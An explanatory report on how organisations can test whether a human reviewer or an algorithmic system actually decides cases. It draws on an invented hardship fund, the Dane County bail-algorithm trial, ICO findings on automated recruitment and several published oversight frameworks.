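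The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who decided one disputed case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers other measures for single cases. One compares the judgment a person should reach from all the evidence with the judgments that her information and the system's information would each support alone. The closer the judgment from all the evidence is to the one from the system's information, the smaller her contribution. Another rates how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. Both require investigators to reconstruct what she knew at the time, which is much easier if someone recorded it.

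### Counting all the applications

An override rate also depends on which cases one counts. The officer with 15 overrides changed 5% of the 300 recommendations she reviewed. But 1,000 people applied to the invented fund, and she never saw 700 of the applications, so she changed 1.5% of all outcomes. A fund could truthfully publish either percentage for the same month. Her responsibility score also falls, from 0.31 to 0.12, if one includes all 1,000 applications and treats removal as a third possible output.

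She visibly changed 1.5% of outcomes, but she may have controlled more. If she is like the officers who judge each file for themselves, she also controlled the other 285 decisions, which brings her total to 30% of all outcomes. Her share is therefore between 1.5% and 30%, and the fund has to run a test to find out where.

### Tests, from weak to strong

Case-handling software often records when a person opens a document and how long it stays open. These logs can rule out a proper review. If the imaginary officer opened the bank statements in only 90 of her 300 cases, she could not have checked them in the other 210. The logs cannot prove that she checked the statements in those 90 cases, because a document may stay open while she is at lunch. Logs cost little to collect, but they are also a form of staff surveillance, so the fund should tell the officer what it records and avoid setting targets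 for reading time.

If officers record their own judgments before they see the recommendation, a reviewer can check whether they change their minds. In an office where officers decide for themselves, their first judgments might differ from the recommendation in 15 of 300 cases, and they would keep to them. In an office where officers defer, their first judgments might differ in 60 of 300 cases, and they would switch to the recommendation in 45 of those. Both offices would end with 95% agreement, but in the second the recommendation would have changed 15% of the decisions.

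Having the officer record her own judgment before she sees the recommendation takes extra time, so a fund might do it for 30 files a month instead of 300. It also changes the behaviour it measures. Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice did less harm to people who had already made a judgment, so the test probably understates how much recommendations sway the officer in her ordinary work. She may also learn to write something noncommittal. The test raises an ethical problem too, because the fund would now hold a record that the officer meant to pay someone until she saw the recommendation to refuse, and the applicant could reasonably want to see that record.

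In a seeded-error test, the tester places recommendations known to be wrong among real ones and counts how many the officer catches. This comes close to measuring the recommendation effect directly. Suppose the officer pays 98% of sound applications when the system correctly recommends payment, but only 60% of equally sound applications when the tester has changed the recommendation to "refuse". The effect on these applications is 38 percentage points.

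The fund needs an independent panel to establish the right answers, and enough seeded errors to estimate how often the officer catches them. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The seeded errors must also resemble those the system makes, because obvious mistakes would make her catch rate look too high. A sudden increase in errors might make her more alert than usual.

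No real applicant should lose a grant because of a test. The fund can use closed or invented cases, or have a colleague intercept each seeded decision before it takes effect. It should tell the officer that such tests happen, though not when. It should use the results to improve the process rather than to punish her for missing errors she had no time to find.

None of these three tests covers the people the system screened out. To include them, the fund can return some removed applications to the officer's list without marking them. Suppose it picks 50 of the 700 at random and she pays 6 of them. She would probably have paid about 84 of the 700, but with such a small sample the true number could be from about 30 to 170. Reading 50 files at 28 minutes each takes about 23 hours.

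The returned files must look like the others. If a low score appears at the top of the page, the test measures her deference to the score as well as the quality of the screening. The six applicants should get their grants, but if perhaps one in eight of the other 650 also deserved help, it would be hard to justify refusing them only because the lottery didn't select them. The fund should decide before the test what result would make it reopen the remaining applications.

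The strongest evidence about real decisions comes from hiding the recommendation from the officer in randomly chosen cases, while the system still calculates one for every case. Any difference between her decisions with and without the recommendation visible, beyond what chance would produce, is then due to the recommendation. With enough information about later outcomes, the fund can also learn whether the recommendations improved her decisions.

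Small organizations may find this difficult. If the fund withheld 150 of its 300 recommendations in one month and agreement was around 80%, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 4.6 percentage points, so the fund could reliably detect only a large effect. Continuing for six months would reduce the standard error to about 1.9 points.

Withholding the system's advice from an officer could harm applicants, which is a good reason not to do it if the fund already has sound evidence that the system improves her decisions. Without that evidence, showing her the advice also puts applicants at risk, and nobody learns whether it helps. The fund would still need to stop the test early if one group was clearly doing worse, and it should withhold only the system's advice, never facts about an applicant.

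### A randomized trial with bail decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. An earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), described it as the first real-world field experiment to give a judge algorithmic advice in randomly selected cases.

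Soon after an arrest, a judge in the county decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses nine factors drawn from the person's age and criminal history. A fixed formula combines the scores with local considerations and recommends one of the two options. In the trial, the judge received the scores and the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, and made the decision in every case.

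The percentages below follow from the published counts, which are interim data.

| Bail trial | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

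The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases even when the judge couldn't see it, presumably because both depended on similar facts. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points (standard error 2.0), to 75.5%, so the effect is probably real but modest. The 75.5% therefore doesn't mean that the PSA was deciding three cases in four.

The overall share of cash bail hardly changed because the PSA made the judge harsher with some people and more lenient with others, so comparing bail totals before and after the county adopted the tool could easily have missed its influence. The trial measured the effect of showing the judge a recommendation, which is a smaller change than reversing one. If the two groups of cases respond similarly, switching the recommendation from "signature bond" to "cash bail" would probably raise the chance of cash bail by about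 12 percentage points.

The same counts can be used to check Douer and Meyer's measure. In cases where the judge saw the PSA, the formula puts the judge's responsibility at about 0.83. Where the judge didn't see it, the correct value is 1, since a hidden score can't influence the decision, but the formula gives 0.91. The result is 0.09 too low because the judge's decisions sometimes match the PSA without being influenced by it, and the formula can't distinguish such agreement from influence.

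Measuring accuracy was harder. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error to release someone on a signature bond who then misbehaved, or to impose cash bail on someone who would have behaved well if released. The second kind of error can't be observed, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Random assignment gets around this problem. It makes the number of people who would behave well about the same in both groups, after adjusting for group size. Some of these people get a signature bond, so the data record their good behavior, and the rest get cash bail. If the judge releases ten more of them when the PSA is available, ten fewer must get unnecessary cash bail. Researchers can therefore measure the difference between the groups' error rates, even though they can't measure either rate itself.

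On this measure, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the PSA automatically would have led to significantly higher error rates for missed court dates and new violent crime than letting the judge decide, with or without the PSA. This was mainly because more people would have had to post cash bail unnecessarily. A large language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse than the judge. So the judge was right to depart from the PSA as often as they did, which an agreement rate could not have shown.

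These results come from one county and one fairly simple tool. A judge who sees the PSA in half of the cases may learn its patterns and apply them in the other half, which would make the measured effect too small. And since every arrested person in the trial came before the judge, the results don't show what happens when a system screens people out before an official sees them. Still, the small effect fits the conclusion of *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges may be unusually confident in their own judgment, and clerks with less time and more to fear from their supervisors could react quite differently to the same advice.

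## Assessing a decision inside an organization

Employers and charities can use their own records and a few small tests to find out whether a person or an algorithm makes their decisions, even though few will run a randomized trial like the one in Dane County. Many probably should check. *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published in March 2026, reports on more than 30 UK employers that voluntarily talked to the regulator about their automated recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported hiring managers' decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

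### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The tools commonly gave each candidate a score for "fit". Hiring managers had to look at the scores on a dashboard and pick candidates for the next stage by hand, so the employers argued that a person made every decision. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one ICO example, a tool marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before clicking to reject them, so the red candidates still get an automated decision.

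Because many employers didn't think they were automating decisions, they had not set up the safeguards that the law requires when they do. The ICO's *Key findings* adds that candidates often received only general information about the tools, and that only a few employers regularly reviewed the results for bias. (Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.)

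The ICO looked at procedures rather than outcomes, and it was not conducting an audit or an investigation. Its findings therefore can't show how many candidates lost a job they should have got. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), 16 companies had already acted on the regulator's recommendations when the report came out.

Organizations' own accounts of their oversight are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organizations using AI said they checked its output, and 2% reported no oversight. That research covers every use of AI, so it doesn't contradict the recruitment findings. But a manager who glances at the red candidates could truthfully say that she checks the output. The ICO also infers that fully automated decisions are rare, partly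 because so many organizations classify their systems as decision support. The recruitment findings are a good reason to doubt this, since the employers seem to have misclassified their systems in this way.

Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warned a company that planned to introduce a tool to score and rank CVs. The company described the tool as support because a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD said that this person must be able to reach an independent conclusion that the score has not already determined.

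### From a class of decisions to a verdict

An assessor should start by defining the class of decisions by what happens to people rather than what reaches a reviewer. For the invented hardship fund, the class is "whether each applicant gets a grant, and how much". An assessor who started with "the applications that the officer reviews" would miss the 700 people whom the system removes. If cases take different routes, as the green and red candidates did, the assessor needs a separate result for each route, because an average would hide the difference.

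The assessor next maps the decision points by listing every choice, by a person or a system, that affects the result, including choices made once a year or by a supplier. The map should also show where one choice limits the next. The people who do the work should help to draw it, because practice can differ from the manual. For example, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, mentions that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides that clerks had the authority to make.

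For each decision point, the assessor then records who controls the evidence, the options, the criterion, the choice and the execution. It is best to record both who has the right to control each one and who has used that right in the past year. Control of the evidence is the hardest to assess from a desk. One practical method is to take ten complete files, list the facts and doubts in each that could change the result, and count how many don't reach the person who signs. That count is a simple measure of what Hill calls the "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds a decision needs and those that the person authorizing it can use.

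The fourth step is to test whether people use their powers, by checking reading logs, planting errors and returning removed files to the reviewer's list. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that people with very little time to decide follow the system's suggestions closely. A test in a quiet week would therefore make the reviewer seem more independent than they are when busy.

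The seeded errors should include both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests above fairness and were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. An officer might similarly catch wrongful approvals, which cost the fund money, but miss wrongful refusals. The assessor should also ask about staff targets. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because management rewarded volume.

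Fifth, the assessor asks who may change each threshold and score, who last changed it, and whether that person could say what a different value would do. The assessor also asks what would happen if the organization switched the system off. An impressive committee may have no control over any of this. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

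Finally, the assessor compares the findings with what the organization has authorized. This should be clear from board minutes, contracts, job descriptions and what the organization tells the people affected.

The table takes the invented fund through all six steps. All of its figures are illustrative.

| Step | What the invented fund finds | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Class of decisions | Whether each of 1,000 applicants a month gets a grant, and how much | To be established |
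| 2. Decision points | The yearly threshold, the screening, the summary, the recommendation, the sign-off and the payment | The screening settles 700 results before the officer sees a file |
| 3. Evidence | The officer can open the bank statements, but did so in only 90 of 300 cases | Mostly the system |
| 3. Options | She can type any amount and open any removed file. In a year she changed 40 amounts and opened no removed files | The officer over amounts, the system over who gets considered |
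| 3. Criterion | "Need" stands for predicted cost, which was the supplier's choice | The supplier |
| 3. Choice | She followed 285 of 300 recommendations | Unclear without a test |
| 3. Execution | The system sends refusals to the 700 itself. Payments wait for her signature | The system over the 700, the officer over payments |
| 4. Use of powers | She decided 38 of 40 test files correctly when the recommendation was right, and 10 of 40 comparable files when it was wrong. She paid 6 of 50 removed applicants whose files the fund returned to her list | The system, in most cases where it is wrong |
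| 5. Rules | The trustees may change the threshold or withdraw the system. They have accepted the supplier's number for five years. Without the system, the officer would need 467 hours a month and has 140 | The supplier |
| 6. Authorization | The minutes approve software to help the officer put files in order. The website tells applicants that an officer decides every case | Nobody authorized the system to refuse anyone |
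| **Verdict** | The system decides who gets considered, under a rule that the supplier controls in practice. It also settles many of the doubtful cases on the shortlist | De facto leadership over the screening, without authorization |

The fund could change this verdict by ending the removals. The system would still sort the files, but officers would read all 1,000, starting with the bank statements. At 28 minutes a file, the fund would need more than three full-time officers instead of one. It would also have to repeat the seeded-error test, because adding officers doesn't help if they defer to the system.

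The trustees could also keep the automatic screening but set its rule themselves. They would replace predicted cost with a measure of sudden need, test it on old applications that an independent panel had decided, and choose the threshold after seeing which applicants the system would remove at several values. They would tell applicants that software does the screening, let the officer hear appeals, and have someone read 50 removed files every quarter. The appeals are necessary because, as the EDPS points out, sampling finds errors after the event and does not help people outside the sample. The system would still remove hundreds of people a month, but on authority that the trustees had given it and could withdraw.

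Adding a second signature would look like oversight but would not change the verdict. Suppose a manager countersigns all 300 of the officer's decisions. The EDPS recommends this "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions, and notes that the two reviewers can work in sequence or separately, without knowing each other's answers. The manager might well catch errors on the shortlist if she judged the files separately, but would probably catch few if she read the same summary with the officer's signature under it. Either way, she would never see the 700 removed applications, and the supplier would still control the rule.

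### Which findings are enough

Some findings are enough on their own to show that a person is not deciding a case. One is that nobody can change the result before it takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to matter, though a person may still be in charge of the rule, as with the trustees' residence requirement. Another is a large recommendation effect. The officer in the example decided 95% of the test files correctly when the recommendation was right and 25% when it was wrong, and the files were otherwise comparable. That gap of 70 percentage points shows that the officer was not deciding the cases, regardless of the officer's training or formal authority.

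A high agreement rate, short reading times, a year without overrides and an unchanged threshold mean little on their own, because they can all have innocent explanations. The ICO was already combining such evidence in 2019, when it wanted organizations to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with a system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

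Combining these findings is useful because one innocent explanation rarely covers them all. If the system were excellent, that would explain why the invented fund's officer agrees with it 95% of the time, and perhaps why nobody has changed the threshold. But it would not explain how she knows the system is excellent, since she left the bank statements unopened in 210 cases and the fund has never tested the system.

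### Setting a threshold

None of these sources gives a universal cut-off, such as an override rate below which the system counts as being in charge. The EDPS explicitly rejects a single model of oversight for every context. An organization has to set its own limits based on what is at stake, whether it can undo mistakes, and how often the system is wrong.

One way to do this is to decide how many uncorrected errors are acceptable and calculate how many the reviewers must catch:

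$$r \geq 1 - \frac{T}{q \cdot (1-a)}$$

- $r$ is the share of the system's errors that reviewers must catch.
- $q$ is the share of the system's outputs of this kind that are wrong.
- $a$ is the share of missed errors that someone still puts right in time, for example on appeal.
- $T$ is the share of uncorrected errors that the organization will accept.

The formula comes from counting the errors that remain uncorrected. A share $q$ of all outputs is wrong, reviewers miss a share $1-r$ of those, and nobody later repairs a share $1-a$ of the missed errors. The product, $q(1-r)(1-a)$, must be no larger than $T$.

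| Illustration | $q$ | $a$ | $T$ | Reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a grant, no appeals | 12% | 0% | 1% | 92% |
| Refusing a grant, appeals repair half the missed errors | 12% | 50% | 1% | 83% |
| The same, with a more accurate system | 3% | 50% | 1% | 33% |
| Paying a grant | 5% | 20% | 3% | 25% |
| Sending a reminder | 5% | 90% | 2% | No minimum |

$T$ reflects the stakes. If 1% of the 700 removed applicants are wrongly refused, that is 7 households a month, and at the 12% the fund found in its sample, it is 84 households a month. The trustees have to decide which number they could defend, since no formula can do that. For reminders, the calculation requires no review, but the fund would still have to check some of them to know that $q$ was still 5%.

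A test result must exceed the threshold by some margin to show that the officer meets it. If she caught 34 of 40 seeded errors, or 85%, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 94%, so she might still fall short of a requirement of 83%. In the example, she caught 10 of 40, which is compatible with a true rate of 13% to 41%, so she clearly fails the requirement.

If no reviewer could realistically reach the required rate, asking people to try harder won't help, and the organization has to improve the system, make its decisions easier to reverse, or stop using it for that purpose. Green similarly argues that a government should not use an untrustworthy algorithm even with human oversight.

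The formula also leaves out the sound recommendations that reviewers wrongly reverse. Hill cites a synthesis of experiments in which people working with AI did no better, on average, than the better of the two alone. The trustees should therefore compare the joint performance of the officer and the system with the performance of each alone. The threshold concerns only whether an arrangement is safe enough, not whether the officer or the system makes the decision.

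### Delegation and drift

Many managers would make the serious argument that they were always in charge because they bought the system on purpose. Organizations run on delegation, and nobody thinks a company has lost control of its wages because a program calculates them. Tan's distinction between making decisions and having the authority to revise how they are made supports this argument. The ICO's recruitment report also leaves employers free to automate decisions if they apply the safeguards. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that, in its October 2026 call for evidence on AI agents, the ICO expects an agent's autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk.

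The argument holds only while someone can monitor the system, revise it and withdraw it. Suppose the invented fund bought its software five years ago, when it had two officers and 400 applications a month, and the software only put the files in order. One officer left and the fund did not replace her. Applications rose to 1,000 a month. During a backlog, someone at the supplier switched on a feature that removes low-scoring applications, and no one switched it off. The trustees chose to adopt the system, but no one decided that it should refuse 700 people a month.

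Similarly, the employers in the ICO's report had chosen decision support but had something else. By contrast, in a survey cited by the ICO and conducted by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. That may well be delegation, because they at least know about it, although a survey can't establish whether they monitor the results.

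How closely an organization has to monitor a system depends on whether the people affected notice its errors. Few boards could explain their payroll software, but employees notice when their pay is wrong and complain within the month. People wrongly removed by a screening system usually have no way of knowing it, so this standard is not too strict for screening.

The three powers also have to exist in practice. The trustees aren't monitoring the system independently if their only information about it is the supplier's monthly report. An officer who has never worked a week without the system can't know whether they could withdraw it.

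Drift can become delegation if the people with formal authority examine the current arrangement, test it and adopt it. Their approval would cover future decisions but would not make last year's refusals right, and the trustees would have to decide whether to reopen them.

### What other frameworks would find

Several published frameworks cover parts of this procedure, and they differ in which of the fund's problems they would detect.

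The EDPS's paper focuses on the person who oversees the system while it runs. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the person must have the means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organizations to presume that the system is deciding and oversee it accordingly, which sensibly puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a person is deciding. The paper covers who sets the rules in less detail, though one of the proposals it reviews would require organizations to justify the system in a detailed report.

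Zheng and colleagues ask who performs each activity and who may authorize what follows, and they treat changing an authorization rule as an action that needs its own owner. They call an approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. An assessor using their 9A framework, which they designed for scientific research, would quickly see that the supplier controls the threshold. The assessor would also ask the right question about the officer's signatures, but the framework has no test for answering it.

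*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes a score for the gap between an organization's documented authority and the authority people actually exercise. An assessor would estimate it from decision logs, an analysis of who influences whom, and structured interviews. Shariff expects power to move to the people who control an AI agent's design and permissions, so another instrument covers who they are. The logs alone could miss the fund's problem with sign-off, because they match the documented authority. The officer is supposed to decide the shortlisted cases, and her signature is on every one.

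Green moves the scrutiny to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and its plan for human oversight, provide evidence that the oversight works, and have the public review and approve the justification. The invented fund would probably have failed at this stage because it had no evidence about its officer. But a review before adoption can't detect a feature that the supplier switches on three years later.

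| Problem in the invented fund | EDPS | Zheng and colleagues | Shariff | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system removes 700 people | Yes, if the fund applies the four conditions to the screening | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the removals were part of the plan |
| The officer signs wrong recommendations | Yes, through audits and planted errors | Suspected, not tested | Perhaps, through interviews | Only if the evidence was gathered beforehand |
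| The supplier controls the rule | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| The arrangement changes after adoption | Yes, through regular audits | Yes, if someone redraws the map | Yes, if someone repeats the measurement | Not without a new review |

None of the four appears to have been tested in practice as a complete method. Shariff says that the score is an unvalidated proposal and that a planned pilot has not yet taken place. Zheng and colleagues used published descriptions to fill in their map for three existing research systems, which shows that the map is usable but not that it finds misplaced authority. Green's proposal rests on a survey of policies and earlier research. Some of the EDPS's individual measures are better supported. In X-ray security screening, for instance, software inserts fictional threats among the real images and immediately tells operators whether they caught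 them.

The six-step procedure combines parts of these frameworks with tests from research on reliance. The procedure as a whole has not been tried out either, so an organization should treat its first assessment partly as a test of the method.

### When to assess again

A verdict applies only to the system, staff and workload the assessor examined. When the supplier installs a new model, the error rate and the seeded-error results are out of date, and reviewers may trust the new model because the old one was reliable. Suppliers don't always announce such changes, so the fund could ask for notice in its contract and run the same hundred old applications through the system every month to see whether any results change.

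More cases or fewer staff leave less time for each file, and a limit is easier to agree on before a backlog than during one. If the trustees in the example decided that a proper review takes at least 20 minutes, the officer's 140 hours would cover 420 files a month, and they would reassess once the shortlist exceeded that number. Losing staff can also make it harder to withdraw the system, because those who left may be the ones who could do the work without it.

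An organization needs to map its decision process again when it gives a system new permissions. If the fund let its system send refusals to shortlisted applicants as well, the officer would no longer sign off before the result went out, and the earlier tests of her reviews would be little evidence about those cases. Legal 500 reports that the UK regulator suggests registering each AI agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. With such a register, the fund could at least notice when the permissions changed.

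Some changes go unrecorded. For example, nobody notes when an officer stops opening the bank statements. The fund should therefore also repeat the tests once a year, even if nothing seems to have changed.
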